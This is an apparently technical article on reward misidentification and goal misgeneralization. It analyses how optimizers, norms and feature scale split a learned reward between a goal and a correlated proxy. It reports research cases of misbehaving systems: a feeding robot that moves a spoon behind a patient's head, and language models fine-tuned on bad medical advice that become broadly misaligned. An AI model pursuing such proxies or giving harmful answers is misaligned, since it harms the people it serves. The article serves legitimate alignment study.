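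If someone is there to answer, the robot does better by asking a question than by doing nothing. Suppose it has time for one trip and can first learn the true weights. It then chooses the feature with the larger weight, for an expected reward of about 1.06, compared with 0.5 for an uninformed trip and 0 for staying put. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such follow-up questions to be the main use of the distribution.

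### What a few separating examples do

A designer who can produce separating examples doesn't need a cautious robot, provided that training gives those examples enough influence. Suppose that in a fraction e of the training episodes the robot reaches an empty corner and gets a reward of 0, and that in the rest it gets the coin in the corner and a reward of 1. With equal scales, ridge regression minimizes

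(1 − e)(w_g + w_p − 1)² + e w_p² + λ(w_g² + w_p²)

Setting the derivatives to zero, as for ordinary ridge regression, and again writing C for the total contribution gives

λ w_g = (1 − e)(1 − C) and (λ + e) w_p = (1 − e)(1 − C)

The right-hand sides are equal, so dividing one equation by the other gives

w_p / w_g = λ / (λ + e)

Without separating examples, the ratio of the corner's weight to the coin's is 1, so the two features split the weight evenly. As e grows relative to λ, the ratio approaches zero and nearly all the weight goes to the coin. When the penalty is 0.01 and 1 percent of episodes separate the features, the ratio is 1/2, and the learned weights are about 0.66 on the coin and 0.33 on the corner. With the same penalty and 10 percent of episodes, the ratio is 1/11 and the weights are about 0.91 and 0.08.

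For unequal scales, the same steps give a ratio of contributions of

c_p / c_g = (s_p² / s_g²) × λ / (λ + e s_p²)

A larger proxy starts with more of the reward, but it loses its share faster because it causes larger errors in the empty corner. The corner's share with a penalty of 0.01 is as follows.

| Separating episodes | Scales 1 and 1 | Scales 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 percent | 0.48 | 0.83 |
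| 1 percent | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 10 percent | 0.08 | 0.09 |

These figures assume that the learner averages the error over the episodes. If it sums the error over n episodes, the ratio at equal scales becomes λ / (λ + ne), which depends on the number of separating episodes, ne, rather than on how rare they are. With a penalty of 1, one separating episode reduces the corner's weight to half of the coin's, and ten reduce it to an eleventh of the coin's.

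With no penalty, the only perfect fit is (1, 0), however small e is. But gradient descent can take a long time to reach it. Starting from zero, the weights first move to roughly (0.5, 0.5), because nearly every episode pushes them both up. This takes a few dozen steps with a learning rate η of 0.025.

From then on, only the separating episodes cause a significant error. Averaged over the episodes, each step lowers the corner's weight by 2ηe w_p. The predicted reward for coin and corner together then falls slightly below 1, and the common episodes correct this by raising both weights equally. The corner regains half of what it lost, and the coin gains the other half. Overall, the corner's weight shrinks by a fraction ηe per step, so halving it takes about 0.69/(ηe) steps. That is about 280 steps if e is 10 percent, 2,800 if it is 1 percent, and 28,000 if it is 0.1 percent.

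The required time is therefore of order 1/e. If the robot trains on one episode at a time, halving the corner's weight takes about 28 separating episodes at this learning rate, and these occur on average once every 1/e episodes. A designer who stops training when the error looks small may stop far too soon, because with e at 1 percent the mean squared error is already down to 0.0025 at the even split.

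### Mazes with the cheese moved

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a similar result for agents trained by reinforcement learning, with returns measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The designer accepts any policy whose average return falls short of the best by no more than a set tolerance. A distinguishing maze is one where pursuing the proxy can lead to a worse result on the true goal. If the fraction of distinguishing mazes in training is no larger than the tolerance, the designer will accept some policy that pursues only the proxy. For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in 1 percent of mazes, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 in average return.

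Their alternative is to minimize the worst-case expected regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best return achievable in a maze. An adversary picks the mazes where the mouse's regret is largest. If the mouse ignores the cheese, these are mazes with the cheese away from the corner, so they become common in training. If a policy's worst-case expected regret is within a given tolerance of the lowest possible, its expected regret is no more than that tolerance under any mix of mazes the adversary could have chosen.

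The experiments used three tasks. In one, the cheese usually lay in the top-left corner, and in another it usually lay on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, but the test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that valued keys for themselves would waste time on them. The fraction of training mazes that distinguished the goal from the proxy ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with additional runs at zero and 100 percent.

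In the corner and key tasks, agents given standard training, which draws mazes at their fixed frequencies, pursued the proxy unless at least about 10 percent of the mazes distinguished it from the goal. In the dish task, 1 percent was enough to prevent this, and an earlier study had found 2 percent enough in a modified version of CoinRun. Much longer training made the standard method slightly more robust in the dish task, as expected if the problem is partly slow learning from rare examples.

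The regret-based methods needed fewer distinguishing mazes. One method keeps a stock of high-regret mazes and replays them, and another also edits them to create similar mazes. In the corner task, every regret-based method learned to pursue the cheese when 1 percent of mazes were distinguishing. When given the exact best return for each maze, the editing method succeeded in all three tasks at every nonzero fraction of distinguishing mazes tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

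A method that doesn't have the exact best return has to estimate regret from the best result so far. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than standard training in the key task. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing mazes, so the mouse rarely got a high return there by chance, and the method underestimated how much better the mouse could have done.

In the main experiments, the edits could not turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could, the method kept the agent from pursuing the proxy, even when the original training set had no distinguishing mazes. Allowing these edits amounts to letting the training method move the coin. It also requires correct rewards in the new mazes. The researchers assume this, but note that in practice rewards may be wrong in such unusual cases.

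### Preference data

People who train a reward model on preferences usually check it on pairs of examples held back from training. If the held-back pairs come from the same source as the training data, they contain just as few examples that separate the goal from the proxy, so a high score is weak evidence of how the model divides the weight between them.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) demonstrate this on three simulated robot tasks. They used a known true reward to generate 52,326 preferences between recorded attempts at each task, and trained a neural network to predict those preferences. They then trained robots on the learned reward and compared them with robots trained on the true one.

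| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored the failing robots higher than the successful ones, so poor optimization does not explain the failures. In almost every recorded attempt at the feeding task, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front, so the distance to the mouth and the signed difference in position, which becomes negative behind the mouth, fell together. The model relied on the signed difference, and the robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

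In the reaching task, removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the result. This didn't help in the feeding task, where the misleading feature was a version of the relevant one. Noise in the preferences made performance much worse, even where accuracy on new pairs didn't drop. Tien and colleagues also tried penalizing the robot for leaving the range of situations in the preference data, but performance got even worse because the robot learned to exploit the penalty term too.

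*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* tests the other half of the fourth view's advice, which is to ask questions. It uses six grid-world tasks. In three, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and calms when the agent stops. In recordings where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops, calm water coincides with success. In the other three, a misleading arrangement, such as a yellow key or a goal in its usual place, appears in 90 percent of training environments.

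The proposed method keeps a probability distribution over the reward network's weights. It repeatedly selects the recording whose rank would reduce the uncertainty most, and a person compares that recording with others until it has a place in a complete ranking. In a task with a row of lava, the average return over five runs was 17.7, compared with 8.7 for standard preference learning. In a version where the goal moved at test time, it was 7.2 compared with 3.5. All the methods did poorly on a task that required finding the right door. The statistical evidence is weak, and two other methods for selecting questions were often no better than standard training.

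The runs differed mainly in whether the reward model learned the misleading feature as its goal. In the lava task, the standard deviation of returns was 12.8 for the standard method, larger than the mean, and 2.0 for the new method. With standard training, the choice between the goal and the proxy could therefore depend on the random seed. But the questions can only be used to rank existing recordings, so they cannot help if the coin lies in the corner in all of them.

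## Which solution does the optimizer choose?

If the coin has a scale of 1 and the corner a scale of 3, gradient descent from zero gives the coin a tenth of the reward. Adam gives it a quarter, with the same episodes and starting weights. Mathematicians have proved which solution the optimizer chooses for most of the optimizers in common use, though many of the proofs concern classification or preference data, where the weights never stop growing.

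### Why preference training has no endpoint

Suppose a person compares episodes and always prefers "coin and corner" to "neither". A reward model trained on these comparisons usually minimizes the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−C)), where C is the total contribution c_g + c_p. The loss is 0.69 when C is 0, 0.31 when C is 1 and 0.0067 when C is 5. Doubling both weights always lowers the loss if C is positive, so no finite pair of weights is best. The weights grow for as long as training continues, and only their direction, the ratio between them, can settle.

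One step of gradient descent with learning rate η adds η s_g / (1 + e^C) to the coin's weight and η s_p / (1 + e^C) to the corner's. Both additions share the factor η / (1 + e^C), so weights that start at zero move along the scale vector, as with squared error. Both contributions keep rising, but the coin's share is 0.1 and the corner's is 0.9 after every step.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove a general version in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. It requires linearly separable data, which for preferences means that some weight vector scores the preferred option higher in every comparison. The margin of a weight vector is the smallest score difference between the preferred and rejected options in any comparison, divided by the vector's length. Gradient descent with a small enough learning rate approaches the direction with the largest L2 margin from any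 starting weights. Each comparison's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as its score difference grows, so the comparisons with the smallest differences eventually dominate the updates.

All the robot's comparisons are alike, so its margin is C divided by the length of the weight vector. Maximizing C for a given length is the same problem as minimizing the length for a given C, so the maximum-margin direction is the direction of the minimum-norm solution. This also holds for the L1 and L-infinity norms.

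If people sometimes give the opposite answer, the data are no longer separable, and the weights stop growing once C matches the frequency of the answers. Of the pairs of weights that fit best, gradient descent then ends at the one nearest its starting point, as it does with squared error.

### One step of Adam

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient (m) and one of its squared gradient (v). At each step it updates both and then changes the weight:

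m ← β₁ m + (1 − β₁) × gradient

v ← β₂ v + (1 − β₂) × gradient²

w ← w − η m / √v

The numbers β₁ and β₂, typically 0.9 and 0.999, set how slowly the averages change. Dividing by √v makes the size of a step depend little on the size of the gradient.

With squared error, initial weights of zero, and scales of 1 for the coin and 3 for the corner, the gradient is −2 for the coin's weight and −6 for the corner's. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.025 raises the weights by 0.05 and 0.15. In Adam, after a standard correction for averages that start at zero, m is −2 and √v is 2 for the coin, while m is −6 and √v is 6 for the corner. The ratio m/√v is −1 for both, so Adam with the same learning rate raises both weights by 0.025.

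On the next step the gradients are −1.8 and −5.4. They remain in the ratio 1 to 3 throughout training, so the corner's m and √v are always exactly three times the coin's, and the factor of three cancels. The two weights stay equal. Setting them equal in w_g s_g + w_p s_p = 1 gives

c_g = s_g / (s_g + s_p) and c_p = s_p / (s_g + s_p)

Each feature's share is proportional to its scale instead of its squared scale, so the coin's share is 0.25 and the corner's is 0.75. Both weights are 0.25. This is the minimum-L-infinity solution, because any other perfect fit has one weight above 0.25.

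A lemma in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) covers this case. It applies to Adam, AdaGrad and RMSProp, which rescale each weight's gradient using its past gradients, when they minimize squared error and the weights start at zero. The lemma uses a vector with one entry per feature. Each entry is the sign of the sum, over all examples, of the feature's value times the outcome. If some multiple of this vector fits the data perfectly, all three optimizers converge to that multiple. For the robot, both signs are positive and 0.25 times (1, 1) fits the data, so all three converge to a weight of 0.25 on each feature.

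Sign descent is a simpler optimizer that moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only to determine whether each weight goes up or down. It reaches the same solution for the robot, provided its steps shrink enough for it to converge.

Adam also divides the missing reward differently when the coin already contributes at the start. A coin that starts with a contribution of 0.5 ends at 0.625 under Adam, compared with 0.55 under gradient descent, because it makes up a quarter of the missing reward under Adam instead of a tenth.

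### What the theorem on Adam assumes

Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, prove the corresponding result for the logistic loss. On linearly separable data, Adam approaches the largest L-infinity margin. They assume that

- every step uses the whole training set
- β₁ is no larger than β₂
- the learning rate falls toward zero, but slowly enough that its sum is infinite
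- no weight starts with a gradient of zero
- the update divides by √v alone, without the small constant that practical versions add

The direction itself converges only if a single direction attains the largest margin. Adam also approaches the largest margin faster than gradient descent. With a learning rate proportional to 1/√t at step t, Adam's distance from that margin is at most a multiple of t^(−1/4), while for gradient descent the distance shrinks only as 1/log t. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, extend the result to models that choose among several classes and also prove it for sign descent.

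In practice, training rarely uses the whole dataset at every step, and using less can change which solution Adam approaches. In *Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) study Adam when it takes one example at a time. They construct datasets in which all the features of any one example have the same absolute value, such as (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2, −2). On these datasets, full-batch Adam approaches the L-infinity solution, but one-at-a-time Adam approaches the L2 solution. This is because one-at-a-time Adam squares each example's gradient before averaging. In these datasets the squares are the same for every feature, so dividing by √v scales all the features equally. On other data, one-at-a-time Adam can approach a solution that is neither of these.

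This exception doesn't affect the robot. The gradients for the two weights are in the ratio 1 to 3 in every successful episode, and both are zero in every failed one, so the factor of three cancels whether Adam averages over one episode or all of them. Adam's division of the reward is less predictable when the proxy is imperfect, because the ratio then varies between examples.

### The stability constant

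Practical versions of Adam divide by √v + ε, where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero (10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch). With the logistic loss, gradients shrink toward zero as the weights grow, so √v eventually becomes much smaller than ε. Adam then divides every gradient by nearly the same number, so it behaves like gradient descent. Earlier work had proved that Adam with a positive ε ultimately approaches the L2 solution, which seemed to contradict the L-infinity result.

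Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, work out how long full-batch Adam takes to move from the L-infinity solution toward the L2 solution. They assume β₁ ≤ β₂, a small fixed ε, and a learning rate proportional to t^(−a), with 1/3 < a ≤ 1. When a < 1, the updates come to resemble gradient descent after a number of steps that grows only as a power of log(1/ε), but the weights are then still close to the L-infinity solution. Moving them a fixed part of the way to the L2 solution takes a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε. When a = 1, the first number of steps is polynomial in 1/ε and the second is exponential in 1/ε.

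The delay occurs because the weights are already large when the updates become gradient-like. Changing the direction of a long weight vector requires a large movement, but the distance gradient descent moves on the logistic loss grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. In experiments on eight synthetic datasets with ε as small as 10⁻¹¹, more than 83 percent of the gap between the two solutions' L2 margins remained after the updates had become strongly gradient-like.

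In the coin and corner example, the simplest version of Adam (β₁ = β₂ = 0, a constant learning rate of 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸) raises each weight by about 0.001 per step until the coin's gradient is as small as ε. This happens after about 4,600 steps, when both weights are near 4.6. The corner's weight then grows faster than the coin's, and the coin's share starts to fall from 0.25 toward 0.1, but it takes more than 10¹⁸ steps to reach 0.15. Anyone who trains the robot with this optimizer will therefore get the L-infinity split, whatever the eventual limit. If the coin and the corner had equal scales, both solutions would split the reward evenly.

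### AdamW and Muon

AdamW is a version of Adam, common in language-model training, that also shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each step. Xie and Li (2024) show in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* that if full-batch AdamW with weight decay λ converges on a convex loss, it converges to the lowest loss attainable with no weight larger than 1/λ in absolute value. The result requires β₁ to be no larger than β₂, and a learning rate that never rises and whose sum over all steps is infinite. If the loss is not convex, the limit is only guaranteed to satisfy the first-order conditions for a minimum under the same constraint.

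A simplified update shows why the limit is plausible. If each AdamW step adds η to a weight w and subtracts ηλw, it moves w a fraction ηλ of the way to 1/λ. Under the logistic loss, both of the robot's weights keep moving toward 1/λ, so with λ = 0.1 they end near 10 and the coin's share is again 0.25. Unlike plain Adam's split under squared error, this result doesn't depend on the starting weights.

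Under squared error, the theorem doesn't determine the division, because a limit of 10 on each weight allows every division between (1, 0) and (0, 1/3), and some with negative weights. The updates determine it instead. Adam's part of the step changes both weights equally, so only the decay changes the difference between them, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ each step. If a robot starts with all its weight on the coin, the difference halves every 0.69/(ηλ) steps, or about 6,900 steps when η is 0.001 and λ is 0.1. As with the penalty on squared weights, the coin loses its initial advantage while the predictions stay almost exactly right, but here its contribution falls toward 0.25 instead of 0.1.

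Muon, a newer optimizer that some developers use for language models, updates each matrix of weights as a whole. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. In its ideal form, Muon sets all the nonzero singular values of the gradient matrix to 1 and moves the weights by the result. A model with one reward output has a single row of weights, so its gradient is also a single row, whose only singular value is its length. Muon therefore divides the robot's gradient by its length and moves the weights in the direction (0.32, 0.95), the same as gradient descent, which gives shares of 0.1 and 0.9. Fan and colleagues likewise remark that this kind of analysis adds nothing when the classifier is a vector.

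For models with several outputs, ideal Muon favors a small spectral norm (the largest singular value), while gradient descent favors a small Frobenius norm (the L2 norm of all the entries together). *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) gives a case with one training example, whose features form a 2-by-2 diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. The Frobenius solution has diagonal weights of 0.4 and 0.2, so the two entries contribute 0.8 and 0.2, following the squared-scale rule. In the spectral solution both weights are 1/3, so the contributions are 2/3 and 1/3, following the scale rule.

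Computing the singular values exactly is slow, so practical Muon divides the gradient by its length plus a small constant, then applies a polynomial to it a fixed number of times, usually five. Wu and colleagues prove that in linear classification on separable data, with a small enough learning rate, these shortcuts change Muon's limit to the Frobenius solution. This happens because, once the gradient is tiny, the procedure multiplies it by a nearly fixed number, similar to the effect of Adam's constant. For the robot's single row, the two norms are identical, and the shortcuts affect only the length of each step.

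### Shares under each norm

The table collects the results for weights that start at zero or, for diagonal networks, very close to it.

| Norm | Training methods that favor it | Coin and corner at scales 1 and 1 | Coin and corner at scales 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Lasso, diagonal networks with tiny starting weights, coordinate descent | Any split with no negative weight | 0 and 1 |
| L2 | Gradient descent with or without momentum, ridge regression, Muon with one output | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.1 and 0.9 |
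| L-infinity | Sign descent, Adam, AdamW | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.75 |

Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step. With scales of 1 and 3, the corner's weight always has the largest gradient, so the coin never gets any weight.

One formula covers all three rows when the scales are unequal. If the norm is the r-th root of the sum of the absolute weights raised to the power r, each feature's share is proportional to its scale raised to the power r / (r − 1). This exponent is 2 when r is 2. It falls toward 1 as r grows, which gives the L-infinity result, and rises without limit as r approaches 1, so the larger feature's share approaches 1. At r = 1.5 the exponent is 3, and the coin's share is 1/28.

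Under every norm in the table, the larger feature gets the larger share, so changing the optimizer can't make a model that favors the corner favor the coin instead if the weights start from zero. If the coin, rather than the corner, had the scale of 3, its share would be 0.9 under gradient descent and 0.75 under Adam. Adam brings the shares closer together than gradient descent does, which raises the goal's share only when the proxy is the larger feature.

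### Features that rarely appear

Adam's equal treatment of features can do harm when many of them are useless. Wilson and colleagues construct a classification problem where a model should use only the first feature, which is the correct label, +1 or −1. Two more features always equal 1. Each example also has features that appear in no other example, one if its label is +1 and five if it is −1.

With more positive than negative training examples, Adam gives the first three features equal weights of 0.25. A new example has none of the rare features from training, so only those three weights affect its score. A positive example scores 0.75 and a negative one 0.25, and the model labels both positive. Gradient descent finds the minimum-L2 solution, which classifies every new example correctly. For 60 positive and 40 negative training examples, this solution puts a weight of about 0.97 on the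 first feature and 0.01 on each of the two constant features. The first feature appears in every example, so it accumulates a large gradient. Gradient descent uses the size of that gradient, which Adam discards.

The same difference affects how well separating examples work. Suppose some of the robot's comparisons are between a coin by the door and nothing, and the person prefers the coin. With all the weight on the coin, both kinds of comparison have the same score difference. Adding weight on the corner would lengthen the vector without raising the smallest difference, so putting all the weight on the coin gives the largest L2 margin. Gradient descent approaches this solution, but extremely slowly, because these data belong to the rare class for which Soudry and colleagues prove an even slower rate than usual.

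Sign descent never approaches the solution that puts all the weight on the coin. The ordinary comparisons always push the corner's weight up, and the new ones don't involve the corner, so the two weights keep growing equally and the coin's share stays at 0.25. This is still a valid solution under the L-infinity norm, because any corner weight between zero and the coin's gives the same margin. A direct comparison, in which the person prefers a coin by the door to an empty corner, removes the tie. The score difference is then w_g − 3w_p, which any weight on the corner reduces, so the L2 and L-infinity solutions both put all the weight on the coin. A designer who trains with Adam should therefore ask people to choose between the goal and the proxy, as well as between the goal and nothing.

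### Training that stops early

The margin theorems describe the limit of endless training. If the robot's weights start at zero and it always finds the coin in the corner, the division of weight between coin and corner stays the same from the first step on, so the limit also describes training that stops early. If the weights start elsewhere, stopping early affects the division.

A robot that already values the coin at 1 never learns to value the corner under squared error. It does learn to value the corner under the logistic loss, because the loss at that point is still 0.31 and both weights keep growing. The example below shows gradient descent with scales of 1 and 3 and a learning rate of 0.025.

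| Total contribution C | Approximate steps | Loss | Coin's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 23 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 600 | 0.0067 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 88,000 | 0.000045 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 1.9 billion | 0.000000002 | 0.15 |
| Limit | | 0 | 0.10 |

The blocking that protects an early goal under squared error therefore protects it much less when people's preferences are unanimous. Most of the goal's losses come within a few hundred steps, and the rest take longer than anyone trains. This is consistent with Soudry and colleagues' result that the training loss falls as 1/t while the direction of the weights usually converges only as 1/log t. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly describes late training as growth in the norm with a slow rotation toward the maximum-margin direction.

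A larger head start persists in practice. If the coin's contribution starts at 10, the model already predicts every answer with near certainty, so its gradients are tiny. The coin's share falls to 0.55 only after about 1.9 billion steps. By the theorem, the starting weights don't matter in the limit, but they determine the coin's share in this robot's reward model at any point where a designer might stop training.

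Soudry and colleagues also trained a neural network to classify images, using gradient descent on small batches. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the data), the norm of the last layer's weights rose from 13.6 to 27.5, and the error on new images fell from 12.4 to 8.9 percent. About two fifths of that improvement came after the training error had fallen to about 1 percent. Gradient descent can therefore keep moving a network from one solution that fits the training data to another after the training error is low.

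### Norms in language-model fine-tuning

For language models, the closest evidence on whether training favors solutions with small norms comes from work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on harmful answers in one narrow area can make it behave badly in many others. A model trained to give bad medical advice could learn to do so only in medicine or could become malicious in general, and both would fit the training data. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a research update on the Alignment Forum, compares the two solutions.

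After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model gave bad advice on about 60 percent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 percent of general ones. To get the narrow solution, the researchers had to penalize changes in the model's answers outside medicine. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. They made three such pairs of models, one by training a single vector added to the network's activations and two by training small sets of extra weights, called LoRA adapters, of different sizes. The norm of the added vector or weights measures how far fine-tuning has moved the model from its starting point.

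They then scaled each addition up and down and measured the loss on the training data. The narrow solution typically needed a larger norm to reach its lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the general solution's. Random disturbances of the same relative size also raised the narrow solution's loss faster than the general solution's. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow models became generally misaligned again.

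This fits the idea that training favors solutions requiring a smaller change in the weights, but a difference in fit could also explain it. The coin and the corner fit their data equally well, whereas the general solution fit the medical data better, so any optimizer that lowers the loss would tend to move toward it. In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers suggested that the general solution fit better because a narrow model has to recognize when a question is medical, and even occasional failures raise the loss sharply. Another commenter doubted that models would often make such a simple mistake.

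Although the general solution changed the weights only slightly, it shifted the probabilities of the model's answers about twice as far from the original model's as the narrow solution did, by a standard measure, even on medical questions. Pretraining seems to have left the model with a direction along which a small change in the weights has large effects. Similarly, in the linear model, a small weight on a feature with a large scale contributes a lot to the reward.

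Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for alternative solutions by varying the learning schedule in one narrow fine-tuning task. They found no strong runs that kept the model better aligned in general at a similar or lower training loss. But they could predict much of the variation in alignment between questions from the model's activations before fine-tuning. Both results suggest that what the model had already learned constrained the outcome more than the schedule did. Testing the norm's role directly would require two solutions with equal training loss but different norms, which neither study had.

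## What determines the scale of a feature?

An engineer sets the scales in the robot's reward model, often without thinking about it. If she codes a visit to the corner as 100 and a picked-up coin as 1, gradient descent from zero gives the coin one part in 10,001 of the reward. Adam gives it one part in 101, and an L1 penalty gives it nothing. A neural network takes in pixels or text, and its own layers compute the features that represent the coin and the corner, so nobody chooses their scales. Several properties of a feature, including its size in an image and how much computation it takes to detect, have an effect similar to that of scale. These properties are harder to measure than a hand-coded scale without first looking at which feature the network learned.

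### Standardized features

Statisticians often deal with arbitrary units by standardizing each feature, which means subtracting its average over the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose the coin feature has a scale of 1, the corner feature a scale of 3, and the robot succeeds in a fifth of its episodes. The coin feature then has an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, while the corner feature has an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 1.2. After standardization, both features equal 2 in every successful episode and −0.5 in every failed one.

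Standardizing makes any two perfectly correlated features identical except possibly in sign, because the size of the constant that relates them cancels. If the constant is negative, the standardized features have opposite signs, and so do their weights. Whether the constant is positive or negative, the features share the reward as they would at equal scales, so L2 regularization divides it evenly.

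Standardizing therefore raises the coin's share if the coin feature had the smaller scale and lowers it if it had the larger one. If the features sometimes occur separately, standardizing also makes their scales depend on how often each occurs. Suppose each feature is 1 when its event happens and 0 otherwise, and the robot gets the coin in a tenth of episodes and reaches the corner in half of them. The standard deviations are then 0.3 and 0.5. Getting the coin raises its standardized feature by 3.3, while reaching the corner raises its feature by 2, so the rarer event has the larger scale.

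### Copies of the same feature

Standardizing doesn't remove duplicate features. Suppose the robot's camera, map, wheel counter and floor sensor all report the corner, so the learner receives four copies of that feature. At equal scales, the minimum-L2 solution puts a weight of 0.2 on each of the five inputs, so the corner gets 0.8 of the reward.

Under L2, k copies of a feature with scale s_p act like one feature with scale √k × s_p, because the squared scales add. Under L-infinity, they act like one feature with scale k × s_p, because the scales themselves add. Under L1, the copies don't change the penalty, because a unit of reward from the corner takes the same total weight whether it comes from one input or four. The table gives the corner's share when the coin has a scale of 1.

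| How the corner reaches the learner | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at scale 1 | Any | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Once, at scale 3 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Four times, at scale 1 | Any | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Four times, at scale 3 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Four times, at scale 0.9 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

In the last row, the norm determines which feature gets more weight. Under L1, the coin gets all the weight because it is the largest single input, while under the other two norms the corner gets more than three quarters.

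When several solutions tie for the smallest L1 norm, training methods that favor a small L1 norm can still give more weight to a feature with more copies. For example, a diagonal network that starts with tiny equal weights on five inputs of equal scale ends with a weight of 0.2 on each. Four of those inputs represent the corner, so the corner again gets 0.8 in total.

### Size and contrast in an image

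In an image, a feature has both a magnitude and a number of copies. Suppose a linear model receives the pixels of a fixed camera, and an object changes the brightness of m pixels by b each. Each of those pixels is a copy of the feature with scale b. The object's contribution is proportional to m × b² under L2 and to m × b under L-infinity, while under L1 only the values of b matter. A corner marker with four times the coin's area and the same contrast gets 0.8 of the reward under both L2 and L-infinity. A marker with the same area as the coin and twice the contrast gets 0.8 under L2, two thirds under L-infinity and all of it under L1.

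Networks that recognize objects in varying positions don't follow this formula exactly, but size affects them in the same direction. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call a feature more available if a model can extract it more easily, and they vary availability separately from how well the feature predicts the label. In one experiment, each image had a circle and a square. Each object's color indicated the correct label 90 percent of the time, so the two colors usually, but not always, indicated the same label. As the researchers enlarged the circle from one to five times its original area, ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, relied on it more. When the circle had four times its original area, the classifier was biased towards it even when its color predicted the label less reliably than the square's.

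A similar effect occurred in a classifier trained on photographs of land birds and water birds, where the bird matched the label in 99 percent of training images and the background matched it less often. The classifier recognized birds against mismatched backgrounds more accurately when the birds were larger. Removing patches of the background, its color or its fine detail also improved accuracy.

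In part of this experiment, the researchers froze a network pretrained to classify ordinary photographs and trained only a new final layer. This is close to a linear model because the layer computes a weighted sum of fixed features, whose scales the pretraining had set. Changes to the background still affected which feature the model used, although pretraining changed the size of the effects.

### Features that are easier to compute

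Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested perfectly correlated features. They drew objects in ten shapes, ten textures and ten colors, then built training sets in which, for example, every triangle was red and every red object was a triangle. Either feature alone determined the label. They then trained two kinds of image classifier and fitted a simple linear model, called a decoder, to recover each feature from the networks' internal activations.

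When color and shape always matched, the decoder recovered color almost perfectly from one of the networks, AlexNet, but recovered shape much less well. In some layers, shape was harder to recover than before training. When shape and texture always matched, shape dominated. In both cases, the dominant feature was the one that was easier to recover from untrained networks, where color was the easiest of the three and texture the hardest.

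But a decoder shows only what a network represents, and a feature that contributes just a tenth of a decision could still be easy to decode. In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen measured each feature's effect on the network's answers directly, using imperfectly correlated features. The network could compute the easy feature as a weighted sum of its inputs, while the hard one required several layers. Although the hard feature matched the label 90 percent of the time, the network relied more on the easy feature when that feature matched the label only 80 percent of the time.

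*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) controls difficulty more precisely by using parities. A parity feature depends on whether an even or odd number of chosen inputs equal −1, and it becomes much harder to learn as the number of inputs rises. In one setup, the core feature was a parity of ten inputs and always gave the correct label. The spurious feature was a parity of four inputs and agreed with the core feature in 90 percent of examples. The network learned the core feature later when the spurious feature was simpler or more strongly correlated with it. Given unlimited fresh examples, the network still learned the core feature when the two agreed 99 percent of the time, but it kept much of its weight on the spurious one.

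Their theory also indicates that the delay in learning the core feature becomes permanent when the spurious feature always agrees with it. Suppose the two features agree in a fraction λ of examples, and one part of the network has learned to predict the label as well as possible from the spurious feature. The gradient that trains the rest of the network on the core feature is then 4λ(1 − λ) times what it would be without the spurious correlation. That factor is 0.36 at λ = 0.9, about 0.04 at λ = 0.99, and zero at λ = 1. A robot that has already learned to value only the corner is in the last case, because its two features always agree.

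### When linear models ignore scale

Hermann and colleagues found that linear models showed little bias toward the larger of two features, which seems to conflict with the squared-scale rule. They scaled one feature by up to 64 times as much as the other and trained networks on 3,200 examples. An eight-layer network preferred the larger feature even when that feature was somewhat less reliable, and deeper networks showed a stronger bias.

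The imperfect correlation explains this. The examples contained only two linearly independent features, which often disagreed, so with squared error and no penalty, only one pair of contributions fits best. Rescaling a feature changes its weight but not its contribution to that fit. Scale affects how fast a linear model approaches the best fit, but it affects the final division only when several divisions fit the data equally well or there is a penalty.

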